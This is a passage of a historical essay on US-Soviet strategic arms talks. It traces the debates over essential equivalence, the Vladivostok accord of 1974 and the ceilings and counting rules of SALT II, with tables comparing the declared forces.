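Kissinger preferred the last, a policy of offsetting asymmetries, under which the Soviet Union could keep more delivery vehicles in total to make up for the American lead in MIRVs. Richardson called such an arrangement "asymmetrical parity" and cautioned that the two sides could not easily move from it to a more equal outcome later. William Rogers, the secretary of state, said the United States would always have to stay ahead in technology, and Clements thought it should plan on doing so. Vice President Spiro Agnew doubted that anyone could count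 on the United States staying ahead.

Kissinger also dismissed the Chiefs' plan, under which the Soviet Union would have no MIRVs on its heavy missiles while the United States would have nearly finished putting them on Minuteman. He told Nixon on the telephone that Clements was "stupid but well meaning", and had the president sign an order telling the Chiefs to fall into line. But his own proposals also favored the United States. Two of his aides, Philip Odeen and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, wrote in September that the MIRV options then under study would require little or no sacrifice from the United States, while the Soviet Union would have to stop at least one new missile. The Soviet Union had already tested its first MIRV in August, and there was no longer a chance of a freeze.

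Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in July 1973, focused on throw weight. He expected Soviet engineers to catch up in MIRVs and accuracy, and the Soviet Union's larger missiles would then put it ahead. According to the OSD Historical Office, he told colleagues that essential equivalence was "our theology" and that they need not be "meticulous" about throw weight as long as the two programmes were balanced. One plan from his department treated the two sides as roughly equal even though the Soviet Union would have almost 80 percent more throw weight. Each side would have 1,000 ICBMs with 3,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union would give up its SS-9s but keep 3 million pounds of throw weight against 1.7 million for the United States.

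Schlesinger and his critics disagreed most about what Minuteman was for. The Defense Department never believed that the Soviet Union could destroy America's ability to retaliate, since submarines and bombers would survive. Schlesinger wanted the option of answering a limited attack with a limited strike on military targets. Crews could retarget Minuteman quickly, and submarine missiles such as Poseidon were not accurate or powerful enough to destroy silos. He feared that without Minuteman a president could do little except attack cities, and that the Soviet Union would respond in kind. Kissinger and Colby answered that even losing most of Minuteman would not threaten the credibility of the deterrent. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs had judged a successful strike on Minuteman "extremely difficult, if not impossible." If the purpose of the force is retaliation, Schlesinger's critics had the better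 case, and the gap in throw weight was tolerable for a long time. Schlesinger's argument also assumes that a nuclear war could stay limited, which nobody could test.

### Balance and stability

Schlesinger gave the clearest explanation of the dispute in October 1974, when he told Ford that SALT had two basic objectives, "arms balance and arms stability". Balance is a comparison between two forces, and equal totals could provide it. Stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, and he argued that this required a treaty to control throw weight and yield as well as numbers. He thought the 1972 agreements had achieved both, because American technology made up for Soviet numbers and neither side's missiles were good enough to destroy the other's silos. He expected better Soviet missiles to have changed this by 1985.

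Equal forces can be unstable. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, with three accurate warheads on each, and an attacker aims two warheads at every silo. The attacker needs 667 missiles to deliver those 2,000 warheads. If the attack works, the attacker has 333 missiles left and the victim has almost none. If every missile had a single warhead, the attacker would have to fire its whole force just to aim one at each silo. The two countries have equal forces in both cases, but a country gains by striking first only when the missiles carry three warheads. Unequal forces can also be fairly stable, as when one country has 600 missiles on hidden submarines and the other has 900.

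The numbers in the first case come from the Defense Department's plan. Schlesinger could have answered that, without the SS-9s, the Soviet warheads would be smaller and less able to destroy silos. But that holds only while accuracy stays poor. The Pentagon itself argued in 1972 that better guidance would eventually make large warheads, and therefore high throw weight, unnecessary. A limit on throw weight would therefore have been more likely to delay the threat to Minuteman than to prevent it.

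### The public definition

In public, Schlesinger made a looser demand. His annual report for fiscal year 1975, as Greenwood and Nacht summarize it, did not call for complete symmetry but insisted that the asymmetries not all favour the Soviet Union. He also found it unacceptable that Moscow might threaten major parts of the American force without the United States "being able to pose a comparable threat". This second condition comes close to the first item on Kissinger's list, equality in first-strike capability. Such equality is hard to reconcile with stability, because if each country could destroy the other's silos, both would have more reason to fire early. Schlesinger told Ford that the United States had chosen small warheads to avoid threatening Soviet silos, but his report asked for larger warheads and more accurate missiles.

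Harold Brown, secretary of defense from 1977 to 1981, gave a fuller definition in his annual reports. Essential equivalence required that Soviet nuclear forces not become usable for political pressure or military advantage, that the balance remain stable in a crisis, that American advantages offset any Soviet ones, and that American forces neither be nor appear inferior. Brown thus made stability part of the definition, whereas Schlesinger had treated stability and balance as separate aims. He also made equivalence depend partly on what other people believed, which could not be established by counting weapons.

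### Equality and equal security

The Soviet standard was "equality and equal security". Under this standard, two countries with the same number of weapons are not equally secure if one faces more enemies, or closer ones. As in SALT I, Soviet negotiators therefore wanted to count American forward-based systems and the nuclear forces of America's allies, and to take geography into account. While in the Soviet Union in May 1973 to discuss a joint statement of principles for the talks, Kissinger reported "the expected differences" over forward-based systems, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

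According to minutes of the National Security Council (1974), Johnson described the Soviet position in October 1974. The Soviet Union wanted a larger force as compensation if the United States would not withdraw its forward-based systems. It also wanted compensation for third countries, which had previously meant Britain and France and now seemed to include China. On geography, the Soviet side mentioned that its submarines had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open sea. When Schlesinger asked what compensation meant, Johnson said greater numbers.

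The Soviet negotiators had a point, since a bomb from an aircraft based in West Germany does the same damage as one from an aircraft based in North Dakota. But they counted selectively. Schlesinger pointed out that the Soviet Union had 600 medium- and intermediate-range missiles, 400 cruise missiles and many medium bombers, and he did not think the United States and its allies were clearly ahead when these were included. Colby told Ford that Moscow included such weapons in its own assessments of the balance, even though it resisted discussing them in SALT.

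The standard was also hard to apply among more than two countries. A country that insists on matching all its rivals combined must be stronger than each of them separately. If three hostile powers all insisted on this, each would need as many weapons as the other two together, which is possible only if none of them has any. A Soviet force equal to the American, British, French and Chinese forces combined would have been much larger than the American one, an imbalance the Jackson Amendment ruled out.

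The two governments could still agree on the phrase "the principle of equality and equal security," which appears in the preamble of a joint draft treaty of November 1975 in the Ford Library. There it committed neither side to a number. American officials had perhaps assumed that such language reflected more agreement than existed. One witness told the U.S. Senate during the 92nd Congress (1971–72) that Washington had entered SALT believing that Moscow wanted strategic stability as Americans defined it.

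### Could the standard justify anything?

Greenwood and Nacht complained in 1974 that participants in the debate used terms inconsistently and left concepts ambiguous. A more serious objection to essential equivalence is that there are half a dozen ways to compare two forces, so each country will be behind on some of them and can call a new weapon a step toward equality. If both do this, they can build indefinitely without either claiming to want superiority.

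Officials on both sides favoured definitions of parity that suited their own forces. In February 1974 the Pentagon's SALT task force argued that equal stocks of weapons would not be real parity, because the United States needed more weapons to cover the larger number of Soviet targets. Colby said Soviet leaders could tell themselves that their new missiles were only narrowing the American lead in warheads. Kissinger's "ideal" limit on missile throw weight, 6.5 million pounds for each side, would have affected no American programme but forced the Soviet Union to phase out its SS-9s. He recalled that Soviet generals at a meeting in the Crimea had also been "yelling about essential equivalence".

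An elastic standard could also excuse a real disadvantage, which was Jackson's reason for opposing Fulbright's phrase "overall equality" in 1972.

The best reply is that no stricter standard would have been neutral. A force of missile A and a force of missile B cannot be equal in launchers, warheads and megatonnage at the same time, so insisting on one measure means choosing whose advantages count. The two countries had built such different forces that they could agree only if a lead in one measure could offset a deficit in another. The standard still excluded some outcomes, such as a treaty that gave the Soviet Union every important lead.

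This reply is stronger for negotiations than for defence budgets. In a treaty, both governments have to accept the comparison, so neither can choose whichever measure it likes. A defence department deciding what to buy doesn't need the other side's agreement. McNamara's standard of assured destruction had at least given planners a level at which they could stop, but a force that must be equivalent to a growing Soviet one has no fixed size.

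Negotiators could avoid some of the argument by choosing a number that everyone could see. In October 1974, Kissinger presented the Joint Chiefs' option to Ford on the premise that equal totals were the "most visible and easily perceived measure of essential equivalence". In a joint paper a year earlier, however, the Pentagon and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had treated equal totals as a political choice that would not ensure the survival of the ICBMs.

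## How did the two sides arrive at equal ceilings in 1974?

Equal totals were the official American position at the Geneva talks in 1974, but the proposal made almost no progress there. In their own dealings with Brezhnev, Nixon and Kissinger first tried a trade of unequal numbers.

### The offer of 1,100 and 700

In March 1974 Brezhnev proposed extending the Interim Agreement by three years, to 1980. The Americans refused because, according to the OSD Historical Office, an extension would have put a low ceiling on Trident missiles without restraining Soviet programmes. In June Nixon instead offered a two-year extension that would cap launchers for missiles with MIRVs at 1,100 for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union.

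Under this offer the Soviet Union would have kept its lead of about 650 missile launchers until 1979, and the United States would have had a lead of 400 in launchers with MIRVs. The American limit left room for all 1,046 missiles with MIRVs that the United States was planning, made up of 550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons. The Soviet limit was much tighter. Kissinger later said that Moscow had wanted a thousand missiles with MIRVs under a five-year agreement as its minimum programme, according to minutes of the National Security Council (1974). The Soviet side rejected the offer. In October it was still unwilling to concede a significant American lead in MIRVs, even for a short extension, according to a briefing paper in the Ford Library's *NSC Meeting, 10/18/1974* (1974).

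Nixon resigned in August, but Kissinger, by now also secretary of state, still liked the idea. At a Pentagon breakfast on 30 August he asked Schlesinger whether the United States could let the Soviet Union have more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVs. Schlesinger replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap" without accuracy and throw weight.

At a National Security Council meeting on 7 October, Schlesinger argued that 300 Soviet missiles with MIRVs beyond the 700 in the June offer would be strategically meaningless. Ford answered that he would like to debate that with 300 more such missiles on his side. According to a White House memorandum of their conversation the next morning, Kissinger complained to Ford that it was absurd to treat anything above 700 MIRVs as useless while treating the difference between 2,000 and 2,200 launchers as decisive.

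Kissinger nevertheless advised Ford to ask for equal totals. He said the Pentagon's arguments were poor but had put Ford "in a box". If Ford offered unequal numbers, critics would accuse him of giving in to Kissinger and of missing a better deal by not waiting six months. Kissinger recommended 2,200 delivery vehicles for each side, with MIRVs on no more than 60 percent of them (1,320). Ford asked whether people would say that such a high ceiling was not arms control. Kissinger agreed that they would, but pointed out that the Soviet Union would have to make cuts. If the Soviets refused, the United States could return to unequal numbers. Ford said he didn't like it but told Kissinger to go ahead.

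### Brezhnev's offer and Kissinger's advice

Kissinger took this proposal to Moscow later in October. Under it, the Soviet Union and the United States would each come down to 2,350 delivery vehicles in 1982 and 2,200 in 1983. Kissinger later told the National Security Council that the first two days in Moscow were "gory". After those two days, he took Brezhnev aside and warned him that the United States would increase its forces without an agreement. He said that 1975 was the time to conclude one because 1976 was an election year.

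Brezhnev accepted 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side. He offered a ten-year agreement with an overall total of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, justifying the difference by British and French submarine missiles. The United States could have a right to 2,400 in 1985, but Brezhnev wanted a letter from Ford promising not to exercise that right.

Kissinger saw little military difficulty in this. The OSD Historical Office quotes the memorandum in which he told Ford that the planned American force came to 1,976 launchers:

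| Planned US force | Launchers |
|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,000 |
| Poseidon submarine missiles | 496 |
| Trident submarine missiles | 240 |
| B-1 bombers | 240 |
| **Total** | **1,976** |

To reach even 2,200, the United States would have needed another 224 launchers, which meant keeping obsolete weapons or buying more new ones. Kissinger considered both expensive and unnecessary. He also thought that the Soviet Union could not turn its extra 200 launchers into a meaningful strategic advantage. The equal limit on MIRVs supports this view, because any launchers above it could only be bombers or single-warhead missiles. But Kissinger advised Ford to press for numerical equality, "given the adverse political reaction you might suffer" from accepting a disparity.

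In *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, Sonnenfeldt forwarded the briefing Kissinger was to give Ford before the summit. The briefing identified two problems with Brezhnev's offer, the appearance of inequality for several years and the principle of counting allied forces. Semenov had already claimed in 1972 a right to more Soviet submarines if America's allies built more of their own, and accepting the principle through an agreed allowance of 200 for British and French missiles would have strengthened that claim.

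Under the American counterproposal, which Kissinger gave Dobrynin on 13 November, the Soviet Union would have 200 more launchers and the United States 200 more missiles with MIRVs through 1983. The limits would be equal in 1984 and 1985. This would give the United States time to build up to 2,400 before the agreement expired, and Ford would not have to sign a letter giving up the right to do so. The proposal also included ceilings of 250 new bombers, 288 missiles on Trident-type submarines and 180 new heavy ICBMs.

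| Proposal in 1974 | Launchers, US / Soviet | With MIRVs, US / Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon, June (missiles only, to 1979) | 1,710 / about 2,358 | 1,100 / 700 |
| Kissinger, October (from 1983) | 2,200 / 2,200 | 1,320 / 1,320 |
| Brezhnev, October | 2,200 / 2,400 | 1,320 / 1,320 |
| US counterproposal, through 1983 | 2,200 / 2,400 | 1,320 / 1,120 |
| US counterproposal, 1984–85 | 2,400 / 2,400 | 1,320 / 1,320 |
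| Vladivostok accord, 1977–85 | 2,400 / 2,400 | 1,320 / 1,320 |

### The first day at Vladivostok

Ford and Brezhnev met on 23 November 1974 at a sanatorium near Vladivostok. Ford said he had put off defence budget decisions until he saw how the talks ended. He told Brezhnev that an agreement had to rest on equivalence, because anything else would be "politically impossible in the United States". Brezhnev said he still preferred to extend the 1972 agreement, and complained that the American position had hardened since October.

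The hardening came partly from a misunderstanding. Brezhnev read the American text as allowing the United States to build 180 heavy missiles in new silos, while a Soviet general drew him diagrams of American silos. Kissinger admitted this reading was reasonable, but said the United States had no such plan and would dig no new silos.

After a break, in a smaller group, Brezhnev asked about unequal limits on both launchers and MIRVs for the whole period. This was close to the trade Kissinger had favoured in August. According to the State Department record, Kissinger replied that "from the strategic standpoint" he would personally prefer it. He said that with equal numbers, the last 200 American launchers would be old systems, usable perhaps against China but not against the Soviet Union. Ford agreed on the substance but said that opponents could use an unequal agreement against him and might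 bring in an administration less committed to détente.

Kissinger probably meant what he said and was not just flattering his host, because he had given Ford the same assessment in private and repeated it to colleagues in December. American officials were therefore insisting on a number that the president and his chief adviser did not think was militarily necessary.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that Ford's argument was one-sided. If the numbers were equal, he said, Soviet leaders would also face questions at home about American bases in Europe, British and French weapons, and the American fleet in the Mediterranean. This was a fair reply to Ford's appeal to domestic politics, though Ford, unlike Brezhnev, had to face an election. Ford said he had understood that forward-based systems would stay out of the agreement. He then offered, "most reluctantly", to give up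 the submarine base at Rota in 1984. In 1972 the White House had cited Rota as one of the advantages that made up for a smaller American submarine force.

Late in the evening Ford summed up the two-stage plan and said the two sides seemed to agree on everything. He was ready to accept fewer American launchers for more than six years, as long as the totals became equal by the end and the United States had a lead in MIRVs in the meantime. Brezhnev then left the room. When he came back, he proposed that each side could have up to 2,400 launchers and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs at any time after the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977.

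This went further than the Americans had asked. The Soviet Union gave up its temporary lead of 200 launchers, but the United States also gave up its temporary lead of 200 missiles with MIRVs. The two sides set the equal ceilings at the Soviet figure of 2,400 instead of the 2,200 that Kissinger had first proposed.

Brezhnev said both leaders could easily explain equal numbers to their peoples. He added that the figures had no practical significance for the Americans, because the Soviet Union never intended to attack them. Kissinger later gave other reasons for Brezhnev's agreement. He thought Brezhnev wanted to strengthen détente, expected that Ford might be in office for six years, and was somewhat afraid of an arms race. Kissinger had also just told the Soviet side that the last American launchers would be poor ones, which may have made the concession seem small.

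### Rights that neither side expected to use

The accord dropped the separate ceilings on new bombers, Trident-type submarines and heavy missiles. When Kissinger asked whether they still applied, Gromyko prompted Brezhnev to insist on complete freedom to mix. But Brezhnev wanted a bomber with several missiles to count for more than a bomber with one. Ford replied that if heavy missiles with MIRVs had no limit of their own, the weapons on a bomber should have none either. Brezhnev asked how an aircraft carrying ten missiles could count as one. They adjourned after midnight without settling how to count bombers that carried missiles.

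The next morning Ford offered to count each ballistic missile on an aircraft as one launcher if its range exceeded 700 kilometres. Brezhnev suggested 600 kilometres, with a complete ban on missiles whose range exceeded 3,000. Ford would accept the ban only if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 heavy missiles. According to the State Department record, Kissinger told the Soviet side that it would make no strategic difference whether they had 200 or 300 such missiles, but that a limit would be "of great help politically" in the United States, where Ford needed something to offset the restriction on American bombers.

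Brezhnev answered that this arrangement did not observe "the principle of equal security", because an aircraft could fire a long-range missile from beyond the reach of Soviet air defences and hit targets deep inside the country. Ford replied that every such missile would count as one of the 2,400 allowed, so the United States would have to give up a land-based missile with the same reach. Ford had the better argument while they were discussing ballistic missiles, since air defences built against bombers could not stop ballistic missiles launched from silos either.

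Dobrynin told his colleagues that the Soviet Union would not want MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles anyway. Brezhnev and Gromyko thought he might be right but wanted to keep the right to exceed that number. After a break of almost an hour, the two sides dropped both restrictions. Kissinger offered to bet "any amount" that the Soviet Union would stay within 200 and that the United States would not build the long-range missiles. Brezhnev said each side would keep the right to proceed.

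Brezhnev wanted a right to missiles that his own ambassador did not expect the Soviet Union to deploy, much as Kissinger had wanted a right, under the 2,400 total, to launchers he thought unnecessary. The Soviet demand carried more risk because an unlimited right to put MIRVs on heavy missiles left open the threat to Minuteman that worried Schlesinger, while equal totals forced neither country to put more warheads on its land-based missiles.

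The public statement from the White House (1974) contained no figures. It allowed each side "a certain agreed aggregate number" of delivery vehicles and a separate agreed number of missiles with MIRVs, based on the Soviet principle of equality and equal security. Ford had told Brezhnev that the document must also refer to equivalence. Equal numbers met the American demand, and the Soviet phrase let Moscow keep saying that more than numbers mattered.

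The two governments recorded the figures in the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* of 10 December. The new agreement was to run from October 1977 to the end of 1985, with talks on further limits and possible reductions starting by 1980–81. A bomber would count as one delivery vehicle, but each air-to-surface missile it carried with a range above 600 kilometres would count separately. Ford had spoken of ballistic missiles, and the document's broader wording later contributed to a dispute over cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft.

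The text gave the Soviet Union no extra launchers to offset forward-based systems, geography or the forces of America's allies. Accepting this was the largest Soviet concession, and Kissinger boasted that it had removed the problem of forward-based systems for ten years. The text did not mention Rota, but Kissinger had promised Brezhnev a separate letter about it, to be delivered when the two sides signed the final agreement.

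### The reaction in Washington

Ford told the National Security Council on 2 December that the main achievement was that "we went from non-equivalence to equivalence". He also said there was no compensation for forward-based systems or for British and French weapons. The ceilings included none, but Ford had offered a concession on the submarine base at Rota when Gromyko complained about those forces.

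The agreement on equal ceilings surprised the people who had pushed for it. Ford recalls in *The Vladivostok Summit Meeting on Arms Control*, the Ford Library's extract from his memoirs, that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs urged him to hold out for equal numbers but doubted that the Soviets would agree. Kissinger told him to "hang tough". Johnson, the chief negotiator in Geneva, reminded the Council that he had always expected equal totals to be very hard to get.

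Ford said that the ceiling was lower than the minimum American intelligence estimate of what the Soviet Union would otherwise build. Colby said that the MIRV ceiling was also below the minimum estimate, but warned that many of the projections were matters of judgment and open to attack. Schlesinger added that the new numbers were lower than those of the Interim Agreement. That was true for the Soviet Union if its bombers are included, since it then had about 2,500 delivery vehicles and would have to remove about 100, but not for the United States, which had about 2,260 by Kissinger's 1973 count and could add 140.

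Kissinger said it made no difference whether the ceiling was 2,400 or 2,200, because both sides had more than enough weapons at any level. Schlesinger asked him not to say this in public, since it would not help the defence budget. He made the same request when Kissinger remarked that forward-based systems could do great damage to the Soviet Union in a first strike. Kissinger's private view was close to Fulbright's in 1972, that beyond a certain point numbers hardly mattered. His remark about forward-based aircraft also supported the Soviet case for counting them.

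Schlesinger was satisfied. He told Ford that the president had "the high ground" because this was "an equal agreement". The accord lacked the limit on throw weight that he had wanted for stability, and he still thought one would have been better for both countries. But he said that the United States could build larger missiles of its own and that the agreement did not allow the Soviet Union to outclass it. He therefore accepted the balance he had asked for without the stability, although the right to build larger missiles would not by itself protect Minuteman.

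The ceiling also gave officials a new argument for spending. Ford said that, having set a cap, "we have to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". Kissinger warned that if Congress refused to fund those forces, the result would be "perceived inferiority". Only weeks earlier, he had described to Ford a planned force that was 424 launchers below the new ceiling.

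## What differences did the equal ceilings leave in place?

The two governments took more than four years to turn the Vladivostok figures into a treaty. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, though the Senate never approved it. The treaty set the same numerical ceilings for both countries, but the forces under them were very different. For each difference, the negotiators either traded something against it or left it out of the count.

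### The ceilings and the declared forces

The treaty has four nested ceilings. The full text is in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

| Ceiling | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft |
| 1,320 | All missiles with MIRVs, plus heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles |
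| 1,200 | All missiles with MIRVs |
| 820 | Land-based missiles with MIRVs |

A Minuteman III silo counted toward all four ceilings, while a silo for a single-warhead missile counted only toward the first. The 1,320 ceiling came from Vladivostok, where it had applied only to missiles with MIRVs. SALT II extended it to bombers equipped for cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead) with a range of more than 600 kilometres. Both countries could still choose their own mix of weapons under each ceiling.

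The delegations also exchanged figures for the forces each country had on the day of signing. In 1972 the Soviet ICBM total had been an American estimate, but this time the Soviet Union supplied its own numbers.

| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| ICBM launchers without MIRVs | 504 | 790 |
| **All ICBM launchers** | **1,054** | **1,398** |
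| SLBM launchers with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| SLBM launchers without MIRVs | 160 | 806 |
| **All SLBM launchers** | **656** | **950** |
| **Heavy bombers** | **573** | **156** |
| **Total delivery vehicles** | **2,283** | **2,504** |
| Total missiles with MIRVs | 1,046 | 752 |

The Soviet Union had 221 more delivery vehicles, and the United States had 294 more missiles with MIRVs. About four-fifths of the Soviet missiles with MIRVs were on land, compared with just over half of the American ones. Three American bombers were equipped for long-range cruise missiles, and no Soviet bombers were.

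The declarations do not include warheads, but the treaty allows a rough estimate because it lists the most warheads each country had tested on each type of missile with MIRVs. At three warheads per Minuteman III, about ten per Poseidon and one per missile without MIRVs, the United States had about 2,150 warheads on land-based missiles and 5,100 on submarines, plus bomber weapons. The Soviet Union had tested its missiles with MIRVs with up to four, six or ten warheads on land, depending on the type, and up to seven at sea. At those maximums, it would have had between 3,200 and 5,700 warheads on land, depending on the mix of types, and about 1,800 on submarines. The real Soviet numbers were probably lower, because it had also tested each of these missiles with a single warhead.

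The United States was well ahead at sea and behind on land. On 31 July 1979, Kissinger, by then out of office, drew attention to the Soviet lead in ICBM warheads in hearings that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *The SALT II Treaty* (1979).

The declarations also leave out throw weight. In 1973 Schlesinger put the Soviet lead in ICBM throw weight at about four to one. That lead had probably not shrunk by 1979, since the Soviet Union was introducing two large new missiles, the SS-18 and the SS-19.

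### Who had to dismantle weapons

To get down to 2,250 delivery vehicles, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 33. The first 104 Soviet removals were due within months of the treaty's entry into force, and the rest during 1981.

The United States would have given up almost nothing in its cuts. According to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, a press report on the hearings, it could meet its obligation by destroying B-52 hulks that were already in storage. Brown explained that the treaty counted such aircraft because the Soviet Union could otherwise have stockpiled bombers without limit. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* put the American total at about 2,240, already under the ceiling, perhaps because that count omitted some of the stored bombers.

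*SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards*, a paper in the CIA's archive, says the Soviet Union would have to dismantle more than 250 operational systems or convert them to other uses. But the Soviet Union could choose which weapons to give up, and *Time* expected it to choose ageing ICBMs from the early 1960s. If all 254 systems were single-warhead missiles, it would lose 254 warheads, a number that 26 SS-18s could carry.

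Meanwhile the Soviet Union was adding missiles with MIRVs. It had 704 on 1 November 1978, according to an earlier data exchange, and 752 when the treaty was signed less than eight months later. The ceiling of 1,200 left room for another 448. The treaty would have reduced the number of Soviet launchers while allowing the number of warheads to grow considerably.

### Counting by type

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the treaty used counting rules to set how each weapon counted toward the ceilings, regardless of what it actually carried. If either country had tested a type of launcher with a MIRV missile, every launcher of that type counted as having MIRVs. All ICBM launchers in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, also counted as having MIRVs.

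These rules mostly worked against the Soviet Union, which had tested its newer missiles both with MIRVs and with a single warhead. A single-warhead SS-18 counted as much toward the ceilings as one with ten warheads.

The test for aircraft was whether visible features showed that a plane could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to add such features to its 31 tankers of a heavy-bomber type within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty exempted the Tupolev-142 by name because it hunted submarines. It also exempted 177 abandoned American silos for Atlas and Titan I missiles.

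### Heavy missiles and throw weight

The Soviet Union had about 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles and the United States had none. The treaty gives neither number, and its rules on heavy missiles were the same for both countries. Neither country could build additional fixed ICBM launchers, convert launchers for light or older missiles to hold modern heavy ones, or put heavy missiles on mobile launchers. Each could introduce one new type of ICBM, but it had to be light. The Soviet Union could therefore keep its heavy-missile silos, while the United States could not acquire any.

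The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly attacked this kind of equality in *SALT II Equality*. She wrote that the administration needed a treaty that "sounds equal" after the embarrassment of 1972, and that the "joker" was the lack of any limit on total carrying capacity. The treaty did lack such a limit. She also wrote that neither country could build an ICBM heavier than the heaviest it already had, but the text refers to the heaviest deployed by either country. On paper, the United States therefore had the same size limit as the Soviet Union, though the other rules prevented it from building an ICBM that large.

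SALT II settled two questions that the 1972 agreement had left open. It defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch weight or throw weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either country had deployed. It also limited any increase in a silo's volume to 32 percent, the result of making a silo 15 percent wider without making it deeper. The definition suited the Soviet Union, because the heaviest light missile was its own SS-19. In *Outlasting SALT II and Preparing for SALT III*, a report for the US Air Force, Hoehn (1979) observed that the Soviet Union had used vague provisions of SALT I, without breaking them, to build a major threat to American ICBMs. The new definition accepted one result of this, the SS-19, as the standard. In return, the United States could build a new missile as large as the SS-19, and was developing one, the M-X.

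The treaty let the Soviet Union keep its larger missiles but restrained throw weight, mainly by limiting how many warheads each missile could carry. Neither country could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type, which meant ten for the SS-18. The new light missile was also limited to ten. A force of 308 heavy missiles could therefore carry at most 3,080 warheads, half the 6,160 it would have had with the 20 small warheads per missile that Schlesinger had thought possible for the older SS-9.

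### Submarines, bombers and cruise missiles

The American advantages were easier to fit under the ceilings. The treaty limited land-based missiles with MIRVs to 820 but had no separate limit for those at sea, so the United States could keep most of its MIRVs on submarines. It had fewer submarine launchers than the Soviet Union, 656 to 950, but more than three times as many with MIRVs.

An ordinary heavy bomber counted as one delivery vehicle, the same as a missile with one warhead, however many bombs it carried. This favoured the United States, which had 573 bombers to the Soviet Union's 156. The advantage was smaller than it looked, since some of the American aircraft were in storage and the treaty did not limit Soviet air defences.

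Cruise missiles caused more trouble. The Vladivostok aide-mémoire counted each long-range air-to-surface missile separately. If that rule had applied to cruise missiles, 120 bombers with 20 missiles each would have used up the whole ceiling of 2,400. SALT II counted each ballistic missile on an aircraft separately but counted a bomber with cruise missiles as one, so the same 120 bombers took up 120 places.

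The gap between the ceilings of 1,320 and 1,200 let a country have 120 cruise-missile bombers alongside a full 1,200 missiles with MIRVs. Each additional bomber reduced the number of MIRVed missiles it could have by one. The United States had 1,046 of these missiles in 1979, so it could have had 274 of the bombers. At 20 cruise missiles each, the maximum for existing types of bomber, they could have carried 5,480. Larger aircraft could carry more, as long as the average across the force did not exceed 28.

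The Soviet Union had the same right to bombers armed with cruise missiles but had declared none, so in practice the rule protected an American programme, much as the heavy-missile rules protected a Soviet force. But the weapons were not equivalent. Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that air-launched cruise missiles react slowly, whereas ICBMs can hit military targets quickly. This made cruise missiles useful for retaliation but poorly suited to a surprise attack.

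The two governments postponed a decision on cruise missiles launched from ships or from the ground. A protocol banned their deployment until the end of 1981, four years before the treaty would expire. It allowed flight tests of missiles with one warhead, so development could continue. Kissinger wanted the Senate to rule out any extension of the protocol unless the Soviet Union accepted similar limits on its weapons aimed at Europe.

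### The Backfire

One of these Soviet weapons was the Tupolev-22M, a supersonic bomber that NATO called the Backfire. American and Soviet officials disagreed about whether it was a strategic weapon. The Soviet Union described it as a medium-range aircraft, but with mid-air refuelling it might be able to reach the United States. The treaty names the existing types of heavy bomber, and the Backfire isn't among them.

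Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement about the Soviet Backfire bomber on 16 June 1979, two days before they signed SALT II. It said that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States, by refuelling or any other means, and would not increase its production rate. Brezhnev confirmed that this rate was no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to it.

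At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could build about 195 more Backfires before the treaty expired at the end of 1985, without giving up any missiles. The letter still imposed a real limit, but an unequal one, because the United States accepted no production quota on any comparable aircraft. If this limit had been in the treaty, the Soviet Union might have asked for a matching limit on American aircraft.

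The agreed statements attached to the treaty contain other one-sided promises. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy its SS-16 light missile. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads and promised not to deploy it with more than three. On a force of 550 missiles, that ruled out 2,200 additional warheads, although the United States had no plans to add them.

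A State Department seminar study from 1979–80, published online as Croker (2012), called the Backfire a "gray area" weapon because it could perform more than one kind of mission. The study concluded that the United States, having agreed not to count the aircraft as a heavy bomber, would find it very difficult to reverse that decision in later talks.

### Weapons outside the count

The treaty defined an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. Together with the list of bombers, this definition kept American forward-based aircraft out of the totals. The definition also excluded the SS-20, a new Soviet missile that carried three warheads and could hit Western Europe from about 3,200 kilometres away.

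According to the OSD Historical Office, American officials had considered four ways to answer Soviet complaints about forward-based systems in 1972. They could refuse to discuss these systems until the two sides had settled the main weapons, promise not to build them up in a way that undermined the agreement, make token concessions, or demand that the talks also cover equivalent Soviet weapons. SALT II came closest to the second option, because each side promised not to get around the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Kissinger worried that this could prevent the United States from sharing technology with its allies, and he asked the Senate to put on record that it did not.

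The totals did not include British and French forces, and the Soviet Union received no extra launchers to offset them. At Vladivostok it had already dropped its demand for 200, but it kept the principle that those forces should be offset. The treaty's preamble refers to "equality and equal security", and so does a joint statement on the next round of talks, SALT III. Under the statement, each country could raise any issue, and negotiators were to consider "factors that determine the strategic situation", a phrase broad enough to include allies and bases.

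Leaving out these weapons made an agreement possible but made the totals less meaningful. Kissinger noted that the United States had assigned some Poseidon submarines to targets that threatened NATO. Those submarines counted towards the American total, while the SS-20s and Backfires they were partly meant to offset did not count towards the Soviet one. The Soviet Union could make a similar complaint about American aircraft in Europe.

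### Hidden advantage or fair trade?

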